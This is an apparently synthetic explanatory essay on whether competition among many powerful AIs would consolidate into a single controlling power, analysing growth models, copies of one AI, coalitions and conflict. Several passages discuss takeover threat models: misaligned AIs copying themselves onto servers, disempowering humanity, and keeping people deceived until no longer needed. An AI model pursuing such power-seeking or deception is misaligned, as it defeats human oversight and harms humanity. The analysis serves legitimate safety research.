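# Whether competition among many powerful AIs would end with one in control

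## What it means for many AIs to give way to one

In research on advanced AI, a multipolar world is one in which several AIs, or several people and organisations acting through AIs, hold power and none can overrule the rest. Some of the AIs may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals that their makers or humanity would reject. Researchers disagree about whether such a world would last. Consolidation, the shift from many holders of power to one, could happen through growth, conquest or agreement, and each route depends on different facts about technology, economics and bargaining.

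In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will shape the future, rather than several that compete or cooperate, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes a misaligned superintelligence that must compete with rivals for what humans produce from one that has no rivals. Humans are in a weaker position in the second case. But rivalry can also endanger humans. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives the example of two misaligned AIs, one of which moves against humans early to get ahead of the other.

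### Singletons and decisive advantages

The usual name for the end point of consolidation is a "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

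Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent AI. Bostrom also allowed for singletons with no central office. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers together make up a singleton. A singleton could also contain a great variety of agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does. All these versions share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own.

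Many writers use "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI, reserves the word for a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. The choice of definition affects whether many AIs count as having given way to one. If forty AIs bound themselves to a common treaty and could enforce it against any defector, they would have ended the multipolar world by Bostrom's definition, even though all forty survived. An alliance that a strong member could leave at will would not meet his definition.

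A decisive strategic advantage is different from a singleton. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defines it as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder might never use the advantage, in which case no singleton follows. A singleton might also form through a treaty, without anyone ever having held such an advantage.

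Humans could also lose control while the AIs remain divided. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes three cases: one AI could take over alone, several could take over by coordinating, or several could grab power separately, with the same combined result. In the third case, one AI might copy itself onto servers in one country and another might later do the same elsewhere, with neither aware of the other. If this happened often enough and people failed to contain it, humanity would be disempowered while the AIs kept fighting each other. Evidence that AIs as a group could overpower people is therefore not evidence that one AI could overpower the rest.

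### Four things that go by the name of increasing returns

Most arguments for consolidation by growth rely on increasing returns, meaning that being larger or further ahead makes further gains easier. The term covers at least four different mechanisms.

With economies of scale, each unit costs less to make as output grows. A bakery that fills a large oven uses less fuel per loaf than one that heats the same oven for a dozen loaves. Learning by doing also lowers costs, but through experience. A carpenter's hundredth chair takes fewer hours than the first, even if the workshop hasn't grown. Network effects make a product more valuable to buyers as more people use it. A messaging app becomes more useful to each person as more of their friends join, so the most popular app attracts the next user.

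The remaining mechanism is a growth rate that rises with size. A savings account would grow this way if it paid 3 percent on small balances and 6 percent on large ones, whereas an ordinary account pays the same percentage on both. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* describes how a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate, and so may double faster than a smaller one did. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, might work similarly.

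These mechanisms can occur separately. For example, an app can take over a market that is not growing, and the bakery's advantage may disappear once its competitor has an oven of the same size. A common measure helps in finding out whether any of these mechanisms would turn a modest lead into dominance.

### The growth test

Let x be the size of a rival, measured in whatever the contest turns on, such as computing power or economic output. Suppose that each rival grows according to

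dx/dt = a·x^p

where a stands for efficiency and the exponent p sets how strongly present size feeds further growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1). If p equals 1, this rate is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is below 1, the rate falls as a rival gets bigger. If p is above 1, the rate rises, and growth is superexponential.

Now take two rivals with the same a, and call the larger one x₁ and the smaller one x₂. The logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate a·(x₁^(p−1) − x₂^(p−1)). That expression is negative when p is below 1, zero when p equals 1 and positive when p exceeds 1. So the ratio shrinks, holds steady or widens, depending on p alone. With p below 1 it goes all the way to 1, because the solution of the equation is

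x(t) = [x(0)^(1−p) + (1−p)·a·t]^(1/(1−p))

and the starting size x(0) contributes a fixed amount to the bracket while the term in t keeps growing. In the long run a head start hardly matters. With p above 1 the ratio widens without limit. When p is 2, for instance, the equation sends each rival to infinity at time 1/(a·x(0)), and the larger one gets there first. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some shortage must stop the leader earlier; the question is how far ahead it is by then.

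A leader that starts at 100 and a follower that starts at 25 show how differently the three cases turn out.

| Exponent | Follower when leader is at 100 | Follower when leader is at 400 | Follower when leader is at 10,000 | Leader's final share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ½ | 25 | 225 | 9,025 | 53% |
| p = 1 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 80% |
| p = 2 | 25 | 31 | 33 | 99.7% |

The absolute gap grows in every row. With p at ½, it goes from 75 to 175 to 975, yet the leader's share of the total falls from 80 percent to 53 because the follower grows by a larger percentage. An argument for dominance therefore has to show that the leader's share grows, not only that the gap does.

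Arguments about AI sometimes confuse a growing absolute gap with a growing share. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming superiority. They say its supporters expect automated research to make progress exponential, so that any gap could only grow and even a small lead would become insurmountable. But if every actor grows exponentially at the same rate, their shares stay the same. The conclusion also requires either growth that is more than proportional to size (an exponent above 1), a leader that is more efficient as well as larger, or a task where the absolute gap matters, as with a weapon that works only above a certain level of capability.

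### What the exponent leaves open

The test comes from chemistry, where researchers used it to study how self-replicating molecules might have competed before life began. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, credit the model to Szathmáry and Maynard Smith and use the traditional names for its outcomes: survival of everybody when the exponent is below 1, survival of the fittest when it equals 1, and survival of the common when it is above 1. These names refer to competitors with different efficiencies, and that difference changes the outcome considerably.

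When the exponent p is below 1, rivals with different efficiencies coexist at different sizes. By the formula in Karev and Koonin, each settles at a fixed share proportional to a^(1/(1−p)), where a is its efficiency. At p = ½, a rival with twice the efficiency therefore ends up four times as large. When p is exactly 1, the more efficient rival eventually takes nearly everything, however small it was at the start. This can be slow, since if one rival's growth rate is one percentage point a year higher than another's, the ratio of their sizes takes about 70 years to double.

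Above 1, size at the start can outweigh efficiency. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, analyze a flow reactor, a vessel in which the total amount of molecules stays constant, so one type can increase only if another decreases. A type that already dominates the vessel keeps out a rare newcomer even if the newcomer replicates more efficiently. If the same held for AIs, a later AI with a better design could displace the dominant one only if its design were better by enough to make up for the late start.

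Even a small departure of p from 1 can have a large effect over time. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) applies the equation to money at an interest rate of 5 percent. Ordinary compounding multiplies any sum by 148 over a century. If p is lowered to 0.95, one euro still grows 87-fold over that time, but a billion euros grows only 5.5-fold. An estimate of p for AI research or an automated economy would therefore have to be quite precise to settle who pulls ahead over a long period of growth.

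The exponent can also depend on circumstances. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule that each help the other to replicate. When replication was slow, their numbers grew superexponentially. When the same molecules replicated quickly, they packed into a cluster that could add copies only at its edge, and growth became slower than exponential. An AI economy's growth might likewise speed up while resources are plentiful and slow down once land, energy or factories limit it, so a value of p measured early may not hold later.

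Finally, the equation assumes that rivals do not interact. Forethought applies the same reasoning to national economies and finds that trade and technological diffusion (the spread of a leader's methods by sale, copying, leaks or theft) can help followers keep up. The equation also omits attacks and alliances, so the test covers only the effects of growth. A rival with a constant share could still lose everything in a war, and several small rivals could combine against a large one.

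### Rival companies and rival AIs

Most of the available evidence on competition in AI concerns companies. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. They also find economies of scale and of scope (savings from making several products together) that may concentrate the market, and they consider the risk that one supplier comes to dominate it. As AI becomes more transformative, they add, market concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

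Competition among autonomous AIs would differ from competition among companies in ways that affect the outcome. The law forbids companies to seize each other's property, and a company that took over a competitor's offices by force would not acquire the skills of the people who used to work there. *Paths to singleton* points out that an AI could copy itself onto captured hardware and put it to work at once, which makes conquest more rewarding, although a defender might rig its hardware or algorithms to become useless on capture. The essay also raises the possibility that two AIs could settle a conflict by combining their goals into one. Shareholders can merge two companies, but they can't merge what the employees want in a comparable way.

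Rivals are hard to count, because there could be far fewer or far more of them than there are AI companies. Sotala, writing as xuenay (2016), noted that a single organisation might deploy several AIs for different purposes, and that these might come into conflict if measures to keep them cooperative failed or had never existed. Conversely, copies of one AI, running for customers all over the world, might share the same goals and act as a single party.

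Evidence about companies bears only indirectly on what AIs would do. It is most useful on physical and technical matters, such as the cost of computing or how quickly a competitor can reproduce a new method, because an AI that depended on the same chips and methods would face similar limits. It is much less useful on conquest or bargaining, where companies' behaviour depends heavily on law and human organisation.

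Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Either one AI's victory or a binding agreement among rivals would fulfil that forecast, but the debate about AI treats them as separate positions. The first is that a single AI wins, because its lead in research, production or territory helps it extend that lead until the others can no longer stop it. The second is that the rivals unite by agreement, because a binding division of resources could leave each of them better off than continued conflict. A third position, opposed to both, is that rivalry lasts, because followers copy the leader, find niches of their own and join forces against any rival that gets too strong.

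## The case that one AI ends up in control

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis predicts that a singleton will eventually form. Part of its appeal is that a multipolar world could end at any time, whereas Bostrom suggested that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough. Suppose a multipolar world has a 1 percent chance of turning into a singleton each year, and that no singleton ever breaks up. The chance that a singleton forms within a century is then 63 percent, and it keeps rising towards certainty over longer periods. But a singleton is no longer almost certain if the yearly chance falls quickly enough. If it starts at 1 percent and declines steadily, halving every decade, the total chance stays below 14 percent however much time passes.

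People who expect a singleton need to explain what would keep pushing the world towards one. Bostrom suggested several possible causes in 2005. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Reliable lie detection would make a central authority easier to run. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction might persuade people to accept such an authority, much as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He also cited the long historical trend towards larger political units. But he said that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if they judged its costs and risks too high.

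Most of this list applies to human governments as much as to AIs. Later versions of the case rely more on things software can do and people can't.

### Second transitions and superorganisms

The chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes two ways an early balance among several powers might collapse without a treaty. One is a second technological transition. Suppose the first wave of machine intelligence consists of whole brain emulations, software models that reproduce the workings of particular human brains. Many parties could own them, so power might stay divided at first. But emulated scientists would go on doing AI research and might eventually build a self-improving AI far more capable than themselves. If that jump in capability were large and fast enough, whoever made it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

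In *Superintelligence 17*, a session of an online reading group on the book, one participant drew the same inference and doubted that a world of emulations would stay multipolar for long. Another thought a second transition might not happen if population growth and redistribution left everybody with too little capital to afford the research it requires.

Machine intelligence has so far come from training neural networks, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument still applies, because a later breakthrough by one AI alone could upset any balance among them. But it assumes that a very large improvement is still possible after the first transition, and that the runner-up is too far behind to make the same improvement before the leader acts.

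The chapter's other route is economies of scale among copied minds. Here Bostrom drew on Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. This willingness has economic value. An operator could save an emulation's state when it was rested and most productive, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An operator could gain even more from experiments, by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist such treatment, but members of a superorganism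 would accept it.

Copies that each run for only a short time, such as an hour, would also keep the same goals, because those goals would have little time to change. Someone could therefore staff an entire army or police force with copies of one trusted mind.

Shulman expected competition to reward these advantages. In a market where emulations earn barely enough to rent the hardware they run on, even a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computing power. A government could forbid superorganisms on its territory, but if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon overtake one that didn't. The country that allowed them might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined a first strike that would destroy the enemy completely but bring a retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe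 for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had rebuilt the hardware.

Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the reasoning to intelligent programs in general.

### Why an organisation of copies might keep growing

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied a similar idea to companies and countries. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Dai observed that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size, even though many industries have large economies of scale that should let the biggest producer keep expanding. They stop because the costs of getting people to work together rise faster than the number of people.

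Dai traced most of those costs to differences in what people want. An employee's aims differ from the owner's, which economists call a principal-agent problem, so the owner has to pay for monitoring and audits. People with different goals also can't rely on each other to reveal what they know. A monopolist that knew how much each customer valued its product could charge each one a penny less than that and make every worthwhile sale. But customers have reason to name a low figure, so the monopolist sets one price for everybody and loses the buyers who would have paid a little less.

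Copies of one AGI could ask each other for the truth and believe the answer if they shared the same goals or all faithfully served one person. Monopolies in different industries could merge and charge each other only what an extra unit costs to make. Since that trust would remove the main limit on an organization's size, Dai saw no reason, considering output alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy. Some governments might notice this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, and countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

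A simple cost curve shows how much depends on that brake. Suppose that each of a firm's n workers makes one unit of output. The firm pays a fixed cost F, a running cost w for each worker, and a coordination cost that grows with the square of the workforce, because the number of pairs who might have to deal with each other grows that way. The average cost of a unit is

F/n + w + c·n

where c sets the size of the coordination cost. The table uses F = 1,000,000, w = 100 and c = 0.01, and then repeats the calculation with c at zero.

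| Workers | Cost per unit with coordination costs | Cost per unit without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 1,110 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 101 |

With coordination costs, the cheapest size for a firm is √(F/c), or 10,000 workers, and a firm a hundred times larger would be far too expensive. If there were no coordination costs, a larger firm would always be cheaper. But because the cheapest size depends on a square root, it would rise only tenfold, to 100,000 workers, if copying removed 99 percent of the coordination cost. Dai's conclusion about the whole economy therefore holds only if that cost disappears almost completely.

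Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, doubted that it would. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled more because their plans were too big and complicated for any employee to understand than because employees wanted the wrong things. Copies with identical goals would still have to keep each other informed. Dai answered that a firm of loyal copies could split into divisions that worked much like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was useful. Shah came to agree that conflicting goals are the larger problem, while Dai remained somewhat uncertain.

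AIs might also communicate much faster than people do, and with fewer misunderstandings. People have to put what they know into words, at a few words a second, and listeners often misunderstand. AIs built on the same network could pass their internal representations to one another directly, at the speed of the links between computers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs what they have learned. The same firm could copy its best managers and whole teams that work well together. Patel was only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

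Loyal copies would also be better at keeping secrets. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI would have "no disgruntled employees ready to be poached by competitors". Human-run projects leak, and their rivals catch up partly through those leaks. An organisation of copies might keep a lead for longer.

### How the first AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note published as work in progress, describes how a single authority could emerge without decades of corporate growth. It assumes that developers can make an AI pursue the goals they choose. Somebody then has to decide whose instructions the first AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the governing board of the project that built it. If AI research then speeds up enough to produce superintelligence, the board will control a system that no one else can match. Forethought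 thinks the project might quickly automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could still choose to give power away, for instance by publishing the model.

Whether one AI project ends up in control depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and could take over the company. A government's project would be harder to stop. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, until they received the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They would have less leverage against a coalition that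 controlled the whole chip supply chain.

The prospect of a world government might provoke a fight. Forethought warns that excluded countries would have more reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the project's facilities. A leader would need to get through this period before it could dictate terms.

The note lists takeover by a misaligned AI as a separate possibility, but much of the reasoning also applies to it. If the board only thought it was in control, the AI would have the position the board expected to hold. But the AI would start without the territory, soldiers and legal claim to obedience that a government's project has, so it would have to keep people cooperating, or deceived, until it could manage without them.

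### Whether copies would share goals

Dai's argument works for copies that have the same goals, but identical software doesn't guarantee that they do. Two copies that each want to keep themselves running may conflict, like two passengers who each want the last seat. Shulman described a partial remedy, in which an emulation that cares equally about two future copies of itself has a reason to make them care about each other. But it would have to arrange this before the copies existed, and a misaligned AI that people had already copied thousands of times would be too late to do this.

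Goals may also drift apart as copies learn from different work. Resetting each copy to a saved state prevents this but discards whatever the copy has learned. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to the 2010 paper, the economist Robin Hanson expected this loss to be serious. There may be no easy way to merge minds that have adapted to different tasks, and the mind that is best on average could be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that a mind's values are stored in a separate file that every part of a large system can share. In nature and in human organisations, values are much more uniform within a single brain or small team than across a species or nation. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would already capture most of the gains Shulman hoped for, so the result might be organisations somewhat larger than today's.

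Dai thought specialisation and loyalty would conflict less for AGIs than for emulations. A company that hires the best emulation for each job ends up with many people who have different values, whereas copies of one AGI could each learn a trade and "probably still maintain value alignment" with the rest. Dai gave no mechanism for this claim about how training affects an AI's goals, and most of the disagreement with Hanson depends on it.

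An AI could also preserve its goals more easily by copying itself than by building a new system. To stay ahead, though, it would probably have to build successors more capable than itself, and it would then face the problem its own makers had failed to solve, which is how to give an AI the goals they intend. A misaligned AI that understood this might prefer to run more copies of itself until it could verify a successor's goals, but its rivals might not wait. Shulman expected that fierce competition could force emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. A long contest could therefore weaken the shared goals that are supposed to give the winner its advantage.

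### Local knowledge and shared errors

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Much of that knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and the people who have it often can't put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) asked whether Hayek's argument would still hold once AI could record such knowledge and process it in bulk.

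In their model, a headquarters deals with N local managers. Coordinating the managers' assets multiplies the value of effort by a factor λ. Managers who own their assets have a stronger incentive to work hard, because they could earn some fraction α of that value on their own, without headquarters. If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the managers should own the assets, as Hayek would have said. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is sure to be more productive whenever

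λ > (N/K) · (1 + α·(N+1)/(N−1))

where K is the number of branches that headquarters can follow at once. Take 100 branches and let α be 0.2. A headquarters that can follow only ten of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort about twelvefold. If it can follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to early signs of the shift in retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, for example where signals take too long to arrive or a case is so rare that no data exist. But they expect such decisions to make up a shrinking part of the economy if AI keeps improving.

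Even where Hayek was right, the objection weakens Dai's argument only somewhat. Hayek showed that central planning is difficult, but an economy with a single owner need not be centrally planned. Each copy of an AI can use local knowledge and make its own decisions while pursuing the same goals as every other copy.

The discipline that comes from outside competition is harder to replace. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argued that internal planning has to be checked against some external measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and that a firm that grew too large might lose touch with it. For this reason Patel didn't think that one giant firm was inevitable. Shah raised a related worry about Dai's divisions, which would no longer compete with outside firms. Dai replied that each could keep separate accounts, so that the owner could close the ones that lost money.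 Shah pointed out that if every division had become a monopoly, the owner would have no alternative supplier. This problem would arise mainly after the contest is over. A country run by one AI could still compare itself with foreign rivals until the last of them had gone, and by then its inefficiency might no longer threaten its hold on power.

Shared errors could matter much sooner. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of containing a certain security hole. Among 100 independently designed systems, an attacker who finds the hole will probably disable one or two at most. If the systems are all copies of one design, the attacker has a 1 percent chance of being able to disable all 100. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the copies risk total defeat from a single flaw, which makes them an attractive target for a rival that couldn't win a longer fight. Bostrom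 observed that a superintelligent singleton could maintain variety within itself. But if its parts were designed and trained differently, it would again face the risk that their goals differed.

### Why only one would win

Even if all these difficulties have solutions and organisations of loyal copies work as well as Dai hoped, every rival with a capable enough AI could reorganise in the same way. Several countries might each put their economy under a single AI and get rid of their coordination costs. The argument explains why there would be fewer and larger organisations, but not yet why there would be only one.

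Larger organisations would still have some advantage. In the last column of the cost table, the organisation with a million workers makes each unit for 101, and a rival a tenth as large makes it for 110. In a single open market, the larger one could set its price at 105 and drive the other out. The gap matters much less between countries, because a 10 percent tariff would protect the smaller producer at home.

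Nor does a fixed cost produce runaway growth. Add one to ordinary exponential growth, so that a rival of size x grows at the rate

dx/dt = g·x − k

where k is the fixed cost that every rival has to pay. A rival smaller than k/g shrinks until it disappears. The others all grow, and the ratio between them settles at a constant. Take a leader that starts at 100, a follower that starts at 25, and a value of 10 for k/g. The leader ends up six times as large as the follower, compared with four times at the start, and its share of the total rises from 80 percent to about 86. Economies of scale of this kind eliminate the smallest competitors and leave the middling ones alive. To get from there to a single winner, one AI would need to be much more capable than the others, or to have begun with far more resources.

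Dai answered that some rivals would refuse to reorganise even though they could. Some countries already have authoritarian governments that would welcome more central control, while others have voters who would oppose it and laws that would obstruct it. Dai argued that if the second group held out and grew more slowly, it would have little influence over the long-term future, and forecasters could mostly ignore it. At the speeds Shulman considered, a delay could leave a country far behind. If economies doubled every four weeks, the economy of a country that started six months late would be about 90 times smaller than that of one that started on time.

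Shah questioned whether countries compete in the way this requires, since inefficient companies go bankrupt but inefficient countries usually survive as long as nobody invades them. Without military competition, governments would have to foresee the long-term effects of AI, accept Dai's argument in particular and be confident enough to act on it. Dai replied that leaders and voters also care about prestige and diplomatic weight, and recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform their own. Dai also acknowledged that the episode is a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

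## The case that rivalry lasts

If Dai is right, several large AI-run organisations would remain, with no clear reason for one to absorb the rest. People who expect such rivalry to last add that competitors that trail the leader can learn from it and join forces against it.

### Progress from many small improvements

In 2008 Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might leap ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because progress in most fields comes from many small improvements that separate groups make and then sell, publish or copy. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would have to outpace everyone else combined. If it traded with other groups to advance faster, its trading partners would advance faster too.

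How far this protects followers depends on how much of the research the leader does. Suppose the leader makes a fraction s of the world's improvements and can use everybody else's, while a fraction f of its own discoveries reach its rivals. If the rivals share freely among themselves, they advance at

1 − s·(1 − f)

times the leader's pace. A leader that makes 5 percent of all improvements and keeps every one secret gains little, since its rivals still move at 95 percent of its speed. If it makes 80 percent of them, its rivals move at only 20 percent.

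Hanson's view therefore suits a field where many groups do research and none does most of it, but it applies less well if an AI has automated its own research, because a single organisation might then make most of the discoveries and have no need to sell them.

### The balancing coalition

Rivals that can't beat the leader separately may be able to do so together. An alliance they form to hold the leader back is called a balancing coalition. Suppose three AIs have 40, 35 and 25 percent of total strength, and the stronger side always wins. The leader can defeat either rival alone but loses to the two together, 60 to 40.

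The main reason to expect a lasting oligopoly, meaning a world with a handful of major powers, is that rivals might catch up with the leading AI or combine against it before it could defeat them. Several AIs might reach a similar level within a few months of each other. If the leader needs months to train each successor, and longer to build chip factories and power plants, it may not have time to disable the others before they catch up. It could still grow faster than they do and slowly pull ahead, but the others would see that it was on course to dominate them and could combine while they were still stronger together.

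In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with an early lead over computer opponents usually ends up with everything, because more land supports more cities, which pay for more soldiers and research. When all the players are people, the others tend to ally against a strong early leader, and long games often settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength. These players can talk at any time and care about little except their relative position, whereas historical rulers had slow messengers and many other concerns. AIs might be more like the players, although in the real world, unlike in most of these games, they could gain a great deal without taking it from anyone.

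Far-sighted allies would also be careful about which rivals they destroy. If the AIs with 35 and 25 percent eliminated the leader, the smaller of them would face a stronger rival alone, so it would do better to weaken the leader without eliminating it.

The same reasoning makes the leader's offers hard to accept. Suppose the leader asks the smallest AI to help destroy the middle one and offers to split the captured strength evenly. The leader would end up with 57.5 percent of the total and the helper with 42.5, so the helper would probably be the next victim. To be safe, the helper would have to demand 25 of the 35 captured points, which would leave both survivors with 50. Three AIs that all understood this might leave each other alone for a long time. But they would need to measure each other's strength accurately, and a sudden breakthrough could upset the calculation.

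### How decisive fighting is

The stronger side doesn't always win real conflicts. Economists often describe the odds with a formula in which the first side's chance of winning is

x₁^m / (x₁^m + x₂^m)

where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths that the two sides bring to the fight, and m is the decisiveness parameter. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that m can be read as a measure of noise. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. When it is high, the stronger side wins more reliably.

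The table applies the formula to the three AIs. The last column assumes that the leader first fights the AI with 35 percent, takes over all its resources while losing none, and then fights the AI with 25 percent.

| Decisiveness (m) | Coalition of 60 beats the leader's 40 | Leader beats both at once | Leader beats them one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 33% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
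| 2 | 69% | 31% | 51% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 62% |

When m is 1, a coalition doesn't change the leader's chance of total victory. The leader beats the first rival with probability 40/75 and the second with probability 75/100, and the product is 40/100, the same as its chance against both at once. A coalition helps the weaker AIs a great deal when m is higher, but harms them when m is below 1, because the leader then has to win only one uncertain contest instead of two. Coalitions are therefore most valuable in the conditions that are most dangerous for weaker rivals. But even at m = 4, the leader defeats the coalition about one time in six, so a multipolar world that fought such a war every decade would be unlikely to last for centuries.

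The value 1 also matters when fighting never stops. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) models contestants who, with no authority above them, divide their efforts between producing and fighting to seize or defend resources. This arrangement lasts only if the decisiveness parameter is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. According to *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken 2006), the arrangement in Hirshleifer's model breaks down abruptly once decisiveness goes above 1.

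A simplified version shows why. Suppose two rivals spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and the formula gives each one's share of all resources after a round instead of its chance of winning everything. If the ratio of their holdings was r before the round, it is r^m afterwards. If they start with 60 and 40, the ratio is 1.5. After four rounds, it falls to 1.03 if m is 0.5, leaving the rivals almost equal, but rises to 657 if m is 2, leaving the weaker rival with almost nothing. The decisiveness parameter m has the same effect as the exponent p in the growth test, though the cause is fighting rather than investment.

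A balance below the threshold can still be very unequal. If one side devotes a larger fraction of its resources to fighting, f₁ against f₂, the ratio of their holdings settles at

(f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m))

when m is less than 1. A side that spends twice as large a fraction ends up twice as large at m = 0.5, but 512 times as large at m = 0.9. The weaker rival might then be unable to maintain itself, which is why Hirshleifer needed a condition on incomes as well. For an AI, the minimum could be the electricity and replacement chips it needs to keep running.

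Hausken obtained the opposite result for groups whose members decide for themselves how much to fight. Each member would like the others to do the fighting, so the whole group fights less, and rivalry can remain stable even when m is above 1. Even so, fewer groups can coexist as fighting becomes more decisive. Copies of one AI that share the same goals would have no reason to shirk, so they would behave more like the single-minded contestants in Hirshleifer's model and would lack the source of stability Hausken found.

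Nobody knows the value of m for a conflict between AIs. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas for any kind of conflict. The value may also depend on how the AIs fight. One undiscovered flaw in a rival's software could give a weak attacker a decent chance of winning, while a long struggle over energy supplies would probably favour the larger side more consistently.

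### Arms races without conquest

Rivals can also drop out without being conquered, simply because keeping up costs too much. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models this process with any number of players, who may be individuals, families or interest groups. Each player builds up power, which decays unless the player pays to maintain it. Building faster costs more per unit. In every period the players compete for a prize of fixed size, and a player with power x wins it with a probability proportional to

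e^(λx)

where λ says how strongly power affects the result. The odds therefore depend on the difference between two players' power, while in the earlier formula they depend on the ratio. Losers go without the prize but keep whatever power they have. Each player belongs to a line of successors and cares only about the current period.

The outcome depends on how closely matched the players are at the start. A player whose rivals are close gains a lot from a little extra power, so well-matched players push each other to build more. Papazyan calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. A player far behind gains little from the same investment and may give up, which is called the discouragement effect. If three players start close together, all three build up to maximum power and remain equal. If two start well ahead, they race each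 other while the third falls further behind, leaving an oligarchy. If one starts far ahead, the others give up and it becomes a dictator.

Equality at full power becomes harder to sustain as the number of players N grows. It is stable only if

λ·(N − 1)/N² > c

where c is the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. The left side is how much that unit adds to a player's chance of winning. It equals 0.25λ for two players, 0.09λ for ten and about 0.01λ for a hundred. In a crowded contest, each player has only a small chance of winning whatever it does, so at some point the last unit is no longer worth its upkeep. With the values in Papazyan's three-player illustration, where λ is 5.5 and c works out at 0.2, up to 26 players can remain equal. In larger groups, the stable outcomes in which anyone holds power are dictatorships and oligarchies with few enough members.

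Applied to AI, the model suggests that thousands of independent AIs would not all remain serious contenders, but it gives no general reason for the number to fall to one. Two or three AIs that began close to each other and well ahead of the rest could remain rivals indefinitely. But the model leaves out coalitions, which Papazyan plans to study. Equality could also survive in larger groups if the prize grew fast enough with the number of players.

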